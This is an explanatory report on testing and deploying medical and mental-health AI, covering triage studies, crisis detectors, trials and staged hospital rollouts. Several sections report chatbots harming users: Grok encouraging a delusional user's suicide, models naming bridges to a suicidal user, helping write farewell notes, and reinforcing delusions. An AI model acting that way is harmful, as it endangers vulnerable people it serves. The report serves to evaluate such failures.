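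Chatbots respond even less reliably to hints. In 2025, Jared Moore and colleagues at Stanford tested whether language models could replace therapists. The models expressed more stigma towards people with schizophrenia or alcohol dependence than towards people with depression. They also replied appropriately to signs of suicidal thoughts, delusions and other symptoms less than 80% of the time, compared with 93% for human therapists. When the user in one test message mentioned losing a job and then asked about tall bridges, some chatbots simply named bridges.

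Newer models show the same weakness in tests. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes 300 role plays by the company Mpathic, designed by 50 clinicians. The six models tested generally handled explicit suicide risk better than unclear cases. Mpathic also tested how the models responded to eating disorders that users presented as fitness or discipline. Common Sense Media tested chatbots with teenagers' accounts and found that they often attributed signs of mental illness to physical health problems.

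In the largest test so far, the nonprofit Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users who were suicidal, psychotic or manic. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), newer models were far less likely than older ones to encourage suicide or reinforce delusions, but most would still help write a farewell note or suicide-themed fiction when the user's distress should have been apparent. Many replies combined advice to seek support with the harmful material, so a grader that looks only for a hotline number would pass them.

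### Delusions and long conversations

Most of these tests use invented users. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) instead used transcripts from 18 people who reported psychological harm, such as delusional thinking, linked to their chatbot use. Newer models replied to each user message in 589 excerpts, which were usually just under 20 messages long. Another model checked the replies for 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or declaring romantic feelings.

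GPT-5.4 showed delusion-related behaviours in 15.6% of its replies, compared with 86.2% of the original replies. That comparison exaggerates the progress because the researchers had deliberately chosen harmful conversations. When they reran the same conversations with GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, it showed these behaviours in only 50.3% of its replies. The fairer comparison is 50.3% to 15.6%, which is still a large improvement. Other models improved much less, and Grok 4.20 remained at about 70%.

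A model can also avoid saying harmful things without giving much help. Qwen3.5-9B had one of the lowest rates of delusion-related behaviour, about 13%, but when users talked about harming themselves or others, it discouraged them only 5% of the time, compared with 63% for GPT-5.4.

Some failures were more common in longer conversations. Adding 350 earlier messages from the same conversation raised the rate of failing to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%. A company that tests only short conversations will underestimate this risk for its heaviest users.

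A weakness of the replay method is that the user's next message comes from the old transcript regardless of what the new model replies. A model that would have calmed the user at message 3 still faces the escalation at message 4. Simulated users can respond to what the chatbot writes but may not write like real people, so a deployer should use both methods. Moore and colleagues also warn that a good score is not evidence of clinical safety, since the replays leave out features such as memory across conversations.

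A smaller test from April 2026 shows how much current products can differ. Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London gave five models conversations with a simulated user who had symptoms of psychosis. IBTimes UK's *Grok Told Delusional User Suicide Was 'Readiness'* reports that Grok encouraged the user's suicide, while Claude urged him to log off and GPT-5.2 refused to draft a letter based on his delusion.

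### Fifteen chatbots on psychiatric triage

In March and April 2026, *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau et al., 2026) tested whether chatbots could judge how urgently someone needed care. Two psychiatrists chose 28 combinations of illness and danger, such as depression with self-neglect. GPT-5.4 wrote four cases for each combination, one at each level of urgency, and one of the psychiatrists checked all 112. Another model rewrote each case as a message of about 560 words, as if from the patient or a relative, and included every fact needed to judge the urgency.

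| Right answer | Correct | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Routine care | 46.2% | 53.8% |
| Assessment within a week | 19.6% | 80.4% |
| Assessment within 24–48 hours | 52.4% | 47.6% |
| Immediate assessment | 94.4% | – |

The chatbots missed 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5%. Because all 15 were tested on the same few emergency cases, the true rate could be from 1.8% to 15.9%. Of the 786 wrong answers, 763 recommended care that was too urgent. Some of these may not be clear errors, because two clinicians who rated the same case chose the same level of urgency only 63% of the time.

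In all 23 missed emergencies, the chatbot advised assessment within 24 to 48 hours. It often recognised that the person was getting much worse, but treated the absence of suicidal intent or violence as a reason to wait. A test set should therefore include emergencies that involve neither, such as a person with psychosis who has stopped drinking.

#### Why stated confidence cannot trigger the handover

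The chatbots also rated their confidence, and 95.6% of the 1,665 ratings were "high", including those for all 23 missed emergencies. A rule that referred every lower-confidence case to a clinician would have referred about 73 cases, none of them missed emergencies. Even if all 73 were errors, about 700 wrong answers would still have been rated high-confidence.

Asking the chatbot again would probably not have helped much, because repeated answers to the same message were nearly identical. The recommended level of urgency is a better trigger for handing a case to a clinician. If the system had handed over every case that the chatbot said needed assessment within 48 hours, a clinician would have seen all 23 emergencies, but also 80% of the cases that could wait a week.

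Adjusting the cut-offs between urgency levels may reduce that problem. The chatbots ranked cases by urgency fairly well and differed mainly in where they set the cut-offs. When the researchers fitted a correction for each chatbot, accuracy improved without more missed emergencies. They tested the correction only on reworded versions of the same cases, so a deployer would have to confirm that it works on new ones.

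Real users also leave out relevant facts. The study gave the chatbots complete information in one message, so it did not test whether they would ask for a missing fact.

### What a crisis alarm is worth

Many companies add a separate detector that scans conversations for signs of a crisis, and some states require companion chatbots to refer suicidal users to help. Suppose a detector checks 100,000 conversations, 150 of which involve a crisis. It flags 90% of the crisis conversations and 1% of the others.

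| | Crisis | No crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 135 | about 1,000 | about 1,135 |
| No alarm | 15 | about 98,850 | about 98,865 |

A detector that catches 90% of crises and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary conversations is accurate by most standards. But ordinary conversations are so much more common than crises that only about one in eight of its alarms is real.

The 99% has to apply to whole conversations. If the detector checks each message separately and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, a harmless conversation with 20 user messages has up to an 18% chance of triggering an alarm. The 100,000 conversations could then produce around 18,000 false alarms.

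The response to an alarm should do little harm to the seven in eight flagged users who are not in crisis. Showing a crisis line and asking directly about suicide meets that condition. Clinicians learn to ask plainly, and studies have not found that asking plants the idea. Sending the police after every alarm is too harmful, because a visit can frighten or endanger the person and teaches users to hide their thoughts next time.

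The direct question also works as a second test. Suppose 80% of the users in crisis say yes, and so do 2% of the others. A counsellor then handles 108 real crises and about 20 false alarms, so more than four in five cases are real. The 27 people in crisis who said no should still see the crisis line, and the chatbot should ask again if they say anything else worrying. Emergency services should be involved only when a trained person judges that someone is in immediate danger and cannot be kept safe another way.

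### Who decides what a good reply is

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed explicit signs of planning or intending suicide, the same rate as in the detector example. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, put this at roughly 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

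According to Platformer, OpenAI said it had cut replies that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80% since August. In its own tests on difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, an updated GPT-5 met the standards 91% of the time, up from 77%. But clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time on whether replies were acceptable. The 91% score therefore depends heavily on whose judgment the automated grader follows.

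More specific questions can make judgments more consistent. VERA-MH, an open-source test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk, checks whether the chatbot detected the risk, asked about it, guided the user to human care, was supportive and stayed within its limits as an AI. It rates each of these as best practice, suboptimal or having high potential for harm.

Bentley and colleagues had clinicians and language models acting as judges rate the same 90 simulated conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The clinicians agreed with one another at 0.77, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and the main AI judge agreed with their consensus at 0.81. But when clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". The AI judges also missed 15% to 23% of the ratings of "high potential for harm", so clinicians need to read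 a sample of the conversations that pass.

The most common serious fault was failing to establish whether the user was suicidal or unsafe. The main judge gave the worst mark for this in half of the conversations. The test may have been too easy, because the simulated users were as open or guarded as intended in only 37% of ratings.

In *VERA-MH*, Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) describe a version with 100 simulated users instead of ten, which they ran on newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. Testing a chatbot costs about $220, so a small company can afford to repeat the test after every update. The test covers only suicide risk and examines only text, so it would miss a hotline banner or a transfer to a counsellor.

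Spring Health, a mental-health company, led the work and employed the clinicians. Mathew reports in *How We Measured the Safety of our Mental Health AI* that the company's own product scored 76 out of 100, then 82 after changes prompted by the first result. The changes may well have helped users, but anyone can download the simulated users' profiles, so a buyer should ask for a retest with profiles the developer has never seen.

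### Checking real conversations

Stamatis and colleagues also examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash. A language model flagged 800 for possible suicide or self-harm risk. Ash's separate detector had caught 456 of these. Psychologists reviewed the rest and confirmed a risk in 80. In 77 of the 80, the chatbot itself had given crisis resources. The other three involved self-harm, not suicide.

The researchers report this as three failures in 20,000 conversations, or 0.015%, but most of those conversations involved no risk, so there was nothing to miss. Among the conversations that did involve risk, the rate is three in 536, or 0.6%, if all 456 detected cases were real, and higher if some were false alarms. The figures also suggest that the detector alone caught at most 85% of the cases, so the second safeguard, the chatbot itself, made a large difference.

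Even 0.6% may be too low, because nobody reviewed the conversations that the language model had not flagged, and these could include the subtlest cases. A deployer that repeats this audit should have clinicians read a random sample of the unflagged conversations. The clinicians should also judge the quality of the help, because giving a phone number counted as success here whether or not it suited the user.

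### Evidence of benefit and evidence of harm

The best-known evidence that mental-health chatbots can help is the trial of Therabot, which Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth published in 2025. They randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to use the chatbot for four weeks or to join a waiting list. Users' symptoms fell by an average of 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for eating-disorder concerns, more than in the waiting-list group.

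Those are large improvements, but the FDA's committee was wary of waiting-list comparisons like this one. The FDA notes that people in mental-health trials often improve on a placebo. It describes trials with a sham or active control that matches the product in everything except the therapeutic element. For a chatbot, the control could be an equally friendly chatbot that only discusses everyday topics.

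The trial is weaker evidence of safety. The staff who monitored the messages stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. Only 106 people used the chatbot, so the trial could easily have missed a rare harm. If none of them had attempted suicide, the true rate could still have been nearly 3%.

A chatbot trial needs about 175 people per group to detect a modest average benefit (0.3 standard deviations). It needs about 23,500 per group to detect a rise in a serious harm from 1 in 1,000 users to 2 in 1,000, so a single trial is unlikely to do both.

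| What the deployer wants to know | Design that could show it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Do symptoms improve? | Randomized trial against a sham or active control | Too small for rare harms |
| Does the chatbot fail in known dangerous situations? | Simulated users and replayed transcripts | Cannot show how often the situations arise, or what users do next |
| How often does it fail in real use? | Audit of random conversations, including unflagged ones | Does not show what happened to the user |
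| Does heavy use lead to dependence or isolation? | Randomized trial over months that measures loneliness and time with other people | People drop out, and controls may use another chatbot |
| Does it contribute to psychosis or suicide attempts? | Consenting users' chats linked to health records, with similar non-users for comparison | People who are already unwell may use chatbots more |

The 18 people in DelusionEval took part because they had been harmed, so their transcripts show how conversations can go wrong but not how often. High user ratings are also poor evidence of safety, because people may rate a chatbot highly when it confirms their delusions. A company can reasonably cite a trial like Therabot's to justify a supervised service for the kind of people who took part. It needs separate evidence on crises, delusions and long-term use before offering the same chatbot without supervision.

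## Testing how patients and clinicians use the output

Most of the tests described so far score what a system writes, but a patient's health depends on what someone does after reading it. The chest-pain app can be accurate and still lead to a bad decision. A user may forget to mention that he fainted. He may read "probably a strained muscle" and skip the line about going to hospital if the pain spreads. He may believe a wrong answer, or ignore a right one because the app sent him to hospital unnecessarily last month.

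A deployer therefore has to test *joint performance*, which is how often people make the right decision with the system compared with how often similar people do without it. Suppose the app gives the right advice 90% of the time when it has the facts, users supply those facts 70% of the time, and they follow right advice 80% of the time. Then only about half of users (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8) supply the facts, get the right advice and follow it.

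### The Oxford study

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested how well people and LLMs perform together, in a study of 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one in which a student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the best of five courses of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

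The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each participant handled up to two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the conditions behind the choice. Each group produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

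| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one when talking with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

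Participants who used a model were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the case was. With 600 responses per group, the study could have missed a difference of about five percentage points in the choice of action, but it would have detected a large benefit.

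The table shows that relevant conditions were lost at two stages. The models mentioned a relevant condition in an average of 95% of cases when the researchers described the case, but in only 69% when participants described it. The share of cases in which participants named a relevant condition in their final answer was lower by at least another 34 percentage points.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out why. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Participants also had trouble choosing among the model's suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 39% were relevant, barely more than among the models' unfiltered suggestions. One participant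 justified a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

The models caused some of the failures. One model recommended an incomplete US phone number and then the Australian emergency number. Two participants described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in similar words and got opposite advice from GPT-4o. In the part of the exchange reprinted in The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), GPT-4o told the user who wrote of "the worst headache ever" to go to the emergency room and the other to rest in a dark room.

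#### Exams and simulated users did not predict the results

The researchers compared these results with two tests that were easier to run. The first used 236 medical exam questions on the same conditions. Sometimes a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario, but fewer than 20% of its users succeeded in that scenario.

The second replaced the participants with language models that played patients. These simulated users chose the right action 57% of the time, and their results varied much less than people's. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated users chose correctly or none did. Their scores only weakly predicted which scenarios people would find hard to judge, and did not predict where people would name a relevant condition. Simulated patients are still a cheap way to find dangerous replies, but a deployer cannot use them to estimate how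 well the public will do.

#### Objections to the study

An expert quoted in heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement* called the comparison with the models alone "somewhat misleading", because people experienced with language models had probably written those prompts. That is a fair criticism of the 95% figure, which measures what a model can do with a complete and well-written case, but it does not affect the comparison with the control group, which matters more to a deployer. The participants were also not ill. They had less reason to be careful than real patients, but they had every fact in front of them, whereas a real patient may not notice a symptom.

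The larger problem is that Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now several generations old. Trials with newer models are scarce. Veeva's *The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration*, a registry entry, describes a completed Chinese trial in which 6,360 people answered a medical question, looked for help from DeepSeek or a search engine, and answered again. The entry gives no results, and the DeepSeek models it names, V3 and R1, are also no longer new.

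### Which problems would outlast better models

Better models should make fewer factual errors, such as giving the wrong phone number, and respond more consistently to similar messages, but they still cannot use a fact that the user never mentions. Doctors elicit such facts by taking a history. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and history alone matched the final diagnosis.

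A chatbot can also take a history, but it has to ask questions. Handler and colleagues found that much newer models still gave specific guidance on most vague questions when doctors wanted more context. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) tested a Google chatbot designed to ask questions before answering. In a randomized, blinded comparison, people rated it more helpful and relevant than an ordinary chatbot, even though they sometimes waited several turns for an answer. The study did not measure whether people made better decisions.

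In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues had people judge how urgently a case needed care before and after using a tool. A good symptom-checking app raised their accuracy from 53.2% to 64.5%, while a language model left it almost unchanged (54.8% before and 54.2% after). A likely reason is that symptom checkers ask a structured series of questions and end with one recommendation, so users omit less information and have fewer options to choose from. Chatbot designers could copy both features.

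Users will probably also continue to have difficulty judging answers. In *Faithful or Just Plausible* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated replies from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The physicians' ratings differed clearly between the models, while the laypeople rated all three about equally good. The sample is tiny, but the result fits earlier evidence that users' satisfaction is a poor measure of accuracy. As models improve, users will see fewer errors and have less reason to check the answers.

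A deployer can run its own version of the Oxford study by recruiting people like its intended users, randomly assigning them to the product or to whatever they would otherwise use, and scoring their final decisions. It should keep the conversations to check whether users left out facts or misread the advice. If 43% of people decide correctly without the product, detecting a rise to 53% takes about 390 people per group, and detecting a rise to 48% takes about 1,550 per group.

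### Does showing uncertainty improve decisions?

A calibrated uncertainty estimate helps only if the reader understands it and can act on it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) tested whether readers can tell from a model's text how sure the model is. In the study, 301 people read models' answers to exam and trivia questions, with explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. The readers, who saw only the text, reached about 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than chance. On the exam questions, they generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

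Steyvers and colleagues then varied the wording and length of the explanations. Readers trusted an answer less when it began "I am not sure" than when it began "I am sure". They also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra text did not help them spot errors. A company that adds a long explanation to an answer that begins "I am not sure" may therefore cancel out that warning.

To estimate the effect of honest wording, the researchers kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. Readers' trust was then closer to the model's accuracy, but their answers to the exam questions were no more accurate, because most of them lacked the knowledge to do better. Readers chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time.

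Kim and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the system expressed doubt in the first person, as in the title, participants agreed with it less and answered more accurately, apparently because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect.

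Showing an AI's confidence as a percentage has had mixed results. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), people predicted strangers' incomes with an AI's help. The percentage helped them judge when to trust the AI, but their predictions were no more accurate. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl and colleagues, 2020), 302 people, mostly doctors, diagnosed skin lesions from images. Seeing the AI's probability for each possible diagnosis raised their accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%. That study compared participants with and without the AI's help, so the gain came from the diagnoses as well as the percentages.

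The best evidence on how people use sets of options comes from outside medicine. Cresswell and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, gave people sets of possible answers to tasks such as labelling images. People were more accurate with conformal sets, which grow when the model is unsure, than with fixed-size sets that contained the correct answer equally often.

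Expressing uncertainty in words or percentages can therefore bring trust closer to accuracy without improving decisions. A doctor who doubts an answer can examine the patient again, but a patient at home may have nothing else to go on. For that patient, the display should state the uncertainty and say what to do next: "I can't tell from this whether it is serious. Call the nurse line tonight." None of these experiments involved ill people deciding about their own care, so a deployer should try two or three displays in its user test and choose the one that leads to the best decisions, regardless of how much people trust it.

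### A clinician's assistant in Kenya

Some of the best evidence from real care comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who train for three years, complete an internship and do much of the work of a family doctor. Penda's assistant, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the officers' notes for mistakes.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the design changed. In the first version, clinicians had to click a button for advice. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct suggestions. The second version runs whenever a clinician finishes an important part of the record. It shows a green tick for no concerns, a yellow bell for moderate ones, and a red pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

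Penda tried checking the record only when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and was reluctant to take it back. Red alerts for incomplete histories also appeared too often in early tests, so Penda made the threshold more lenient.

Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to clinicians who did or did not have the second version of the tool. Independent physicians who read the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool, or about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits. On follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they did not feel better, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers came from Penda and OpenAI, which makes the underlying model.

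#### The randomized trial

An independently led trial followed, though its team included Penda staff. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. It occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not.

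The table gives odds ratios adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians. A ratio above 1 means the outcome was more common with the tool.

| Outcome | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 |
| Appropriate diagnosis in the record | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
| Appropriate treatment plan in the record | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |
| Correct antibiotic use | 0.86 | 0.48 to 1.55 |
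| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 0.85 | 0.67 to 1.08 |
| High patient satisfaction | 1.02 | 0.70 to 1.49 |

The adjustment changes the main result from slightly more failures to fewer. Adjusting was reasonable because some clinics contributed far more patients to one group than to the other. The adjusted estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but the interval runs from 13 fewer to one more, so the trial did not show that patients did better.

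The records improved much more clearly than other measures of care. In both studies, reviewers judged quality from the clinicians' notes, which AI Consult also checks and prompts clinicians to complete. Some of the apparent reduction in errors may therefore reflect better note-taking. There were also signs that care itself changed. Antibiotic costs fell by about $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 it cost to run the model. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who says the tool led her to refer a baby whose heart defect she would otherwise have missed.

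Rare successes like that one are hard to detect in a trial where 98% of patients recover anyway. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on hospital admissions and deaths. Their trial was also too small to rule out rare injuries, although independent reviewers linked none of its 33 serious events to the tool.

#### A chatbot that interviews patients

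Evidence from real clinics is more limited for systems that talk to patients directly. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports on a study at one hospital in which physicians watched every conversation. They never had to stop one on safety grounds, but they corrected or added to as many as six. By the rule of three, the true rate of conversations that need stopping could be as high as about 3%. The study had no comparison group and, like the Therabot trial, tested only a supervised chatbot.

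### When reviewers defer to the system

Many deployers rely on a clinician to catch the system's errors, but critics argue that this adds little safety because reviewers tend to accept what a machine suggests. Experiments with deliberately wrong advice support the critics. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings presented as an AI's. When the suggestions were right, the radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly. When the suggestions were wrong, the least experienced radiologists rated 20% correctly and the most experienced 46%. Tschandl and colleagues also found that a faulty AI misled doctors at every level, including experts.

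A small randomized pilot, *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students*, found a similar pattern in teams. Students with a language model were no faster or more accurate in simulated emergencies than students without one. They also talked to each other less and often left the decision to the model. In three of the 18 scenarios, every team with the model chose a wrong answer.

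Clinicians also often fail to benefit from good output. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult cases. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors using GPT-4 must have ignored much of its good advice or failed to get it from the model.

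Penda's clinicians also did not always follow good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts and judged the advice safe and appropriate in 918, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Clinicians fully followed 195 alerts, partly followed 573 and ignored 232. The experts considered 284 of these responses justified, so at least 521 of the 805 decisions not to follow an alert fully were unjustified. The review covered only red alerts. A deployer should also sample cases where clinicians saw a green tick, because a tick over a real mistake may reassure them.

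Evidence that advice is ignored does not show that human review is an effective safeguard. A clinician who often rejects advice, regardless of whether it is correct, loses the benefit of correct advice and still lets errors through. A deployer has to measure decisions separately for correct and incorrect advice, as in this hypothetical test on 1,000 cases.

| Correct decisions | Assistant right (900 cases) | Assistant wrong (100 cases) | All |
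|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Doctors with the assistant | 855 | 40 | 895 |

The assistant improves the total, so the hospital has good reason to use it. But doctors catch only 40 of the 100 errors, not the 80 a hospital might expect because they decide 80% of cases correctly on their own. If the 60 they miss include many emergencies, the assistant could do more harm than good despite the better total.

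A hospital can test whether its clinicians catch wrong AI suggestions by planting some among past cases and having the clinicians review them under normal time pressure. The planted errors should be fairly rare, because reviewers who see one every few cases become more alert than they would be at work. The hospital can also compare ways of presenting the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that people relied less on wrong advice when they had to think first, for instance by making their own decision before seeing the AI's suggestion. Participants liked those designs least, so a hospital that chose its display by a satisfaction survey might well reject the safest one.

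## Releasing the system in stages and monitoring it

Tests with past cases, scripted patients and planted errors cannot show everything that happens once a system runs on live records. Blood results may arrive late, alerts may come in bunches, and clinicians may use the tool in ways nobody tested. Releasing the system in stages exposes fewer patients to the failures the tests missed.

### From silent trial to full use

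In a silent trial, staff don't see the system's output, and the hospital can test alert thresholds and the fit with daily work as well as accuracy, according to *Artificial intelligence in context* (2025). Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* notes that no formal guidelines exist for running such a trial, so the hospital has to decide how long it should last. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* bases the length on how common the outcome is and how far ahead the model predicts. A hospital that sees 58 sepsis cases a month would need about three and a half months to reach the 200 cases required for a calibration check.

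*From prediction to practice* reports a 13-month silent trial of a model that predicts which patients will miss an MRI appointment. The hospital ran the trial before acting on any prediction. On 5,882 appointments, the AUROC was 0.61, compared with 0.65 in the earlier validation, partly because the mix of appointments had changed. Prostate scans, for example, had risen from 2% or 3% of the total to 5%.

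| Stage | Who uses the output | What to measure | What stops the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Nobody | Calibration, alerts per day, missing data, results by patient group | A missed acceptance criterion, or more alerts than staff can answer |
| Pilot | 10 to 20 trained clinicians | Whether they understand the output, why they reject it, how long checking takes | A severe error that the clinicians did not catch |
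| Limited release | Some wards or clinics, while similar ones wait | Decisions and outcomes, compared with the places still waiting | No improvement in decisions, or too many errors in weekly reviews |
| Full use | Everyone in the intended use | Calibration, handovers, overrides, sampled outputs, complaints | Too many errors, missing input data, or an untested model change |

A chatbot cannot run silently, so it starts with a supervised stage in which staff read messages as they arrive and can step in. The company can then reduce supervision gradually, counting missed crises at each step.

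The team that built or bought the system should not decide alone whether it moves to the next stage. A committee that includes clinicians and safety staff can compare the results with criteria written beforehand. Any of a few named people should be able to switch the system off immediately, but restarting it should require the committee's approval. If nobody is named, the job may fall to no one, a problem that *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* examines through interviews.

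### What two hospital programmes caught and spent

Duke University Health System in North Carolina built Scout, a language-model tool that answers questions about a patient's record and cites a source for each claim. It does not diagnose or recommend treatment. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes its release. In a randomized trial in late 2025, Scout cut the time clinicians needed for a task by 37.6% without an unacceptable loss of accuracy. Duke began a limited launch with 213 staff. Its security office approved wider use in early April 2026, and the compliance office and the committee that oversees clinical algorithms did so later that month. On July 9, Duke opened Scout to 8,306 accounts but required each user to take a course of about 11 minutes first.

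The staged release exposed at least two serious defects. In April, clinicians testing a discharge-summary task noticed that the model sometimes misread descriptions of doses and added them up wrongly. The totals looked plausible, so only reviewers who knew how doctors write such notes could spot the error. Duke instructed the model to copy medication details word for word and never to calculate a dose. No affected summary had entered a patient's chart. In May, testing revealed a rare fault that could have let Scout answer without supporting evidence. The team moved the evidence check to just before the final answer and added two automatic tests that run before every deployment.

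Both discoveries came more than six months after the first users got access, and Duke kept adding users during the security review. A stricter programme would have finished the review before adding more users.

Model charges came to about $131,000 for 80,465 tasks over 11 months, not counting staff time. The median cost per task fell from $1.35 in February to $0.27 in early August. Part of the drop came from replacing the option to search a patient's whole history with a two-year window, although users can still enter earlier dates by hand. Such a change can also affect answers, so a deployer should retest questions that depend on old records.

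Duke also sets rules for prompts that users save and share. A prompt needs a success rate above 85% on at least five patient cases before a handful of colleagues can try it, and at least 30 evaluated runs before about 20 colleagues can. Even after five perfect cases, the true failure rate could be 45%, and after 30 perfect runs it could be almost 10%. That may be acceptable while a clinician checks every answer, but not for unsupervised use. Of 752 saved prompts, only two had completed approval for the whole health system.

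Stanford Medicine took a similar approach with ChatEHR, which also answers questions about patients' records. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports that it grew from 15 users in January 2025 to 150 by June. After executives approved the results in August, Stanford opened it to about 7,000 clinicians. Summaries contained an average of 2.49 unsupported claims during the pilot and 2.33 after release, so quality did not decline, but half of the summaries still had two or more. The model cost about $1,500 a month to run.

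### What to monitor

Many sources advise monitoring AI after release, but few give practical detail. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* cites a review which found that 84% of implementation frameworks covered planning and only 24% covered improvement after release. The FDA has suggested ideas for monitoring, and accreditation guidance recommends it, but deployers have to choose their own measures and limits.

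| Measure | Warning sign | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Observed events drift away from the number predicted | Few events each month; treatment changes the outcome |
| Share of cases handed over | A sudden rise or fall | The mix of patients may have changed for a harmless reason |
| Overrides by clinicians | A rise, or a fall to almost none | Clinicians may be wrong, or may have stopped checking |
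| Expert review of a random sample | More errors than expected | Reviewers miss errors, especially when tired |
| Complaints and harm reports | Any report of serious harm | Most users never report anything |

Detecting drift in a score's calibration can take months. With 58 expected sepsis cases a month, chance alone can move the ratio of observed to expected cases from about 0.75 to 1.25. Three months of data narrow that range to about 0.85 to 1.15. If the drift is real, the hospital can often recalibrate the score.

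The share of cases the system hands over to a clinician is available the same day. Kelly gives the example of a mental-health screening tool that abstains when its uncertainty is higher than in 95% of validation cases. It should abstain on about 5% of similar patients. If it starts abstaining on 12%, the patients or the data have probably changed. A sudden fall in abstentions is also worrying, because the tool may be answering cases it used to pass to a clinician.

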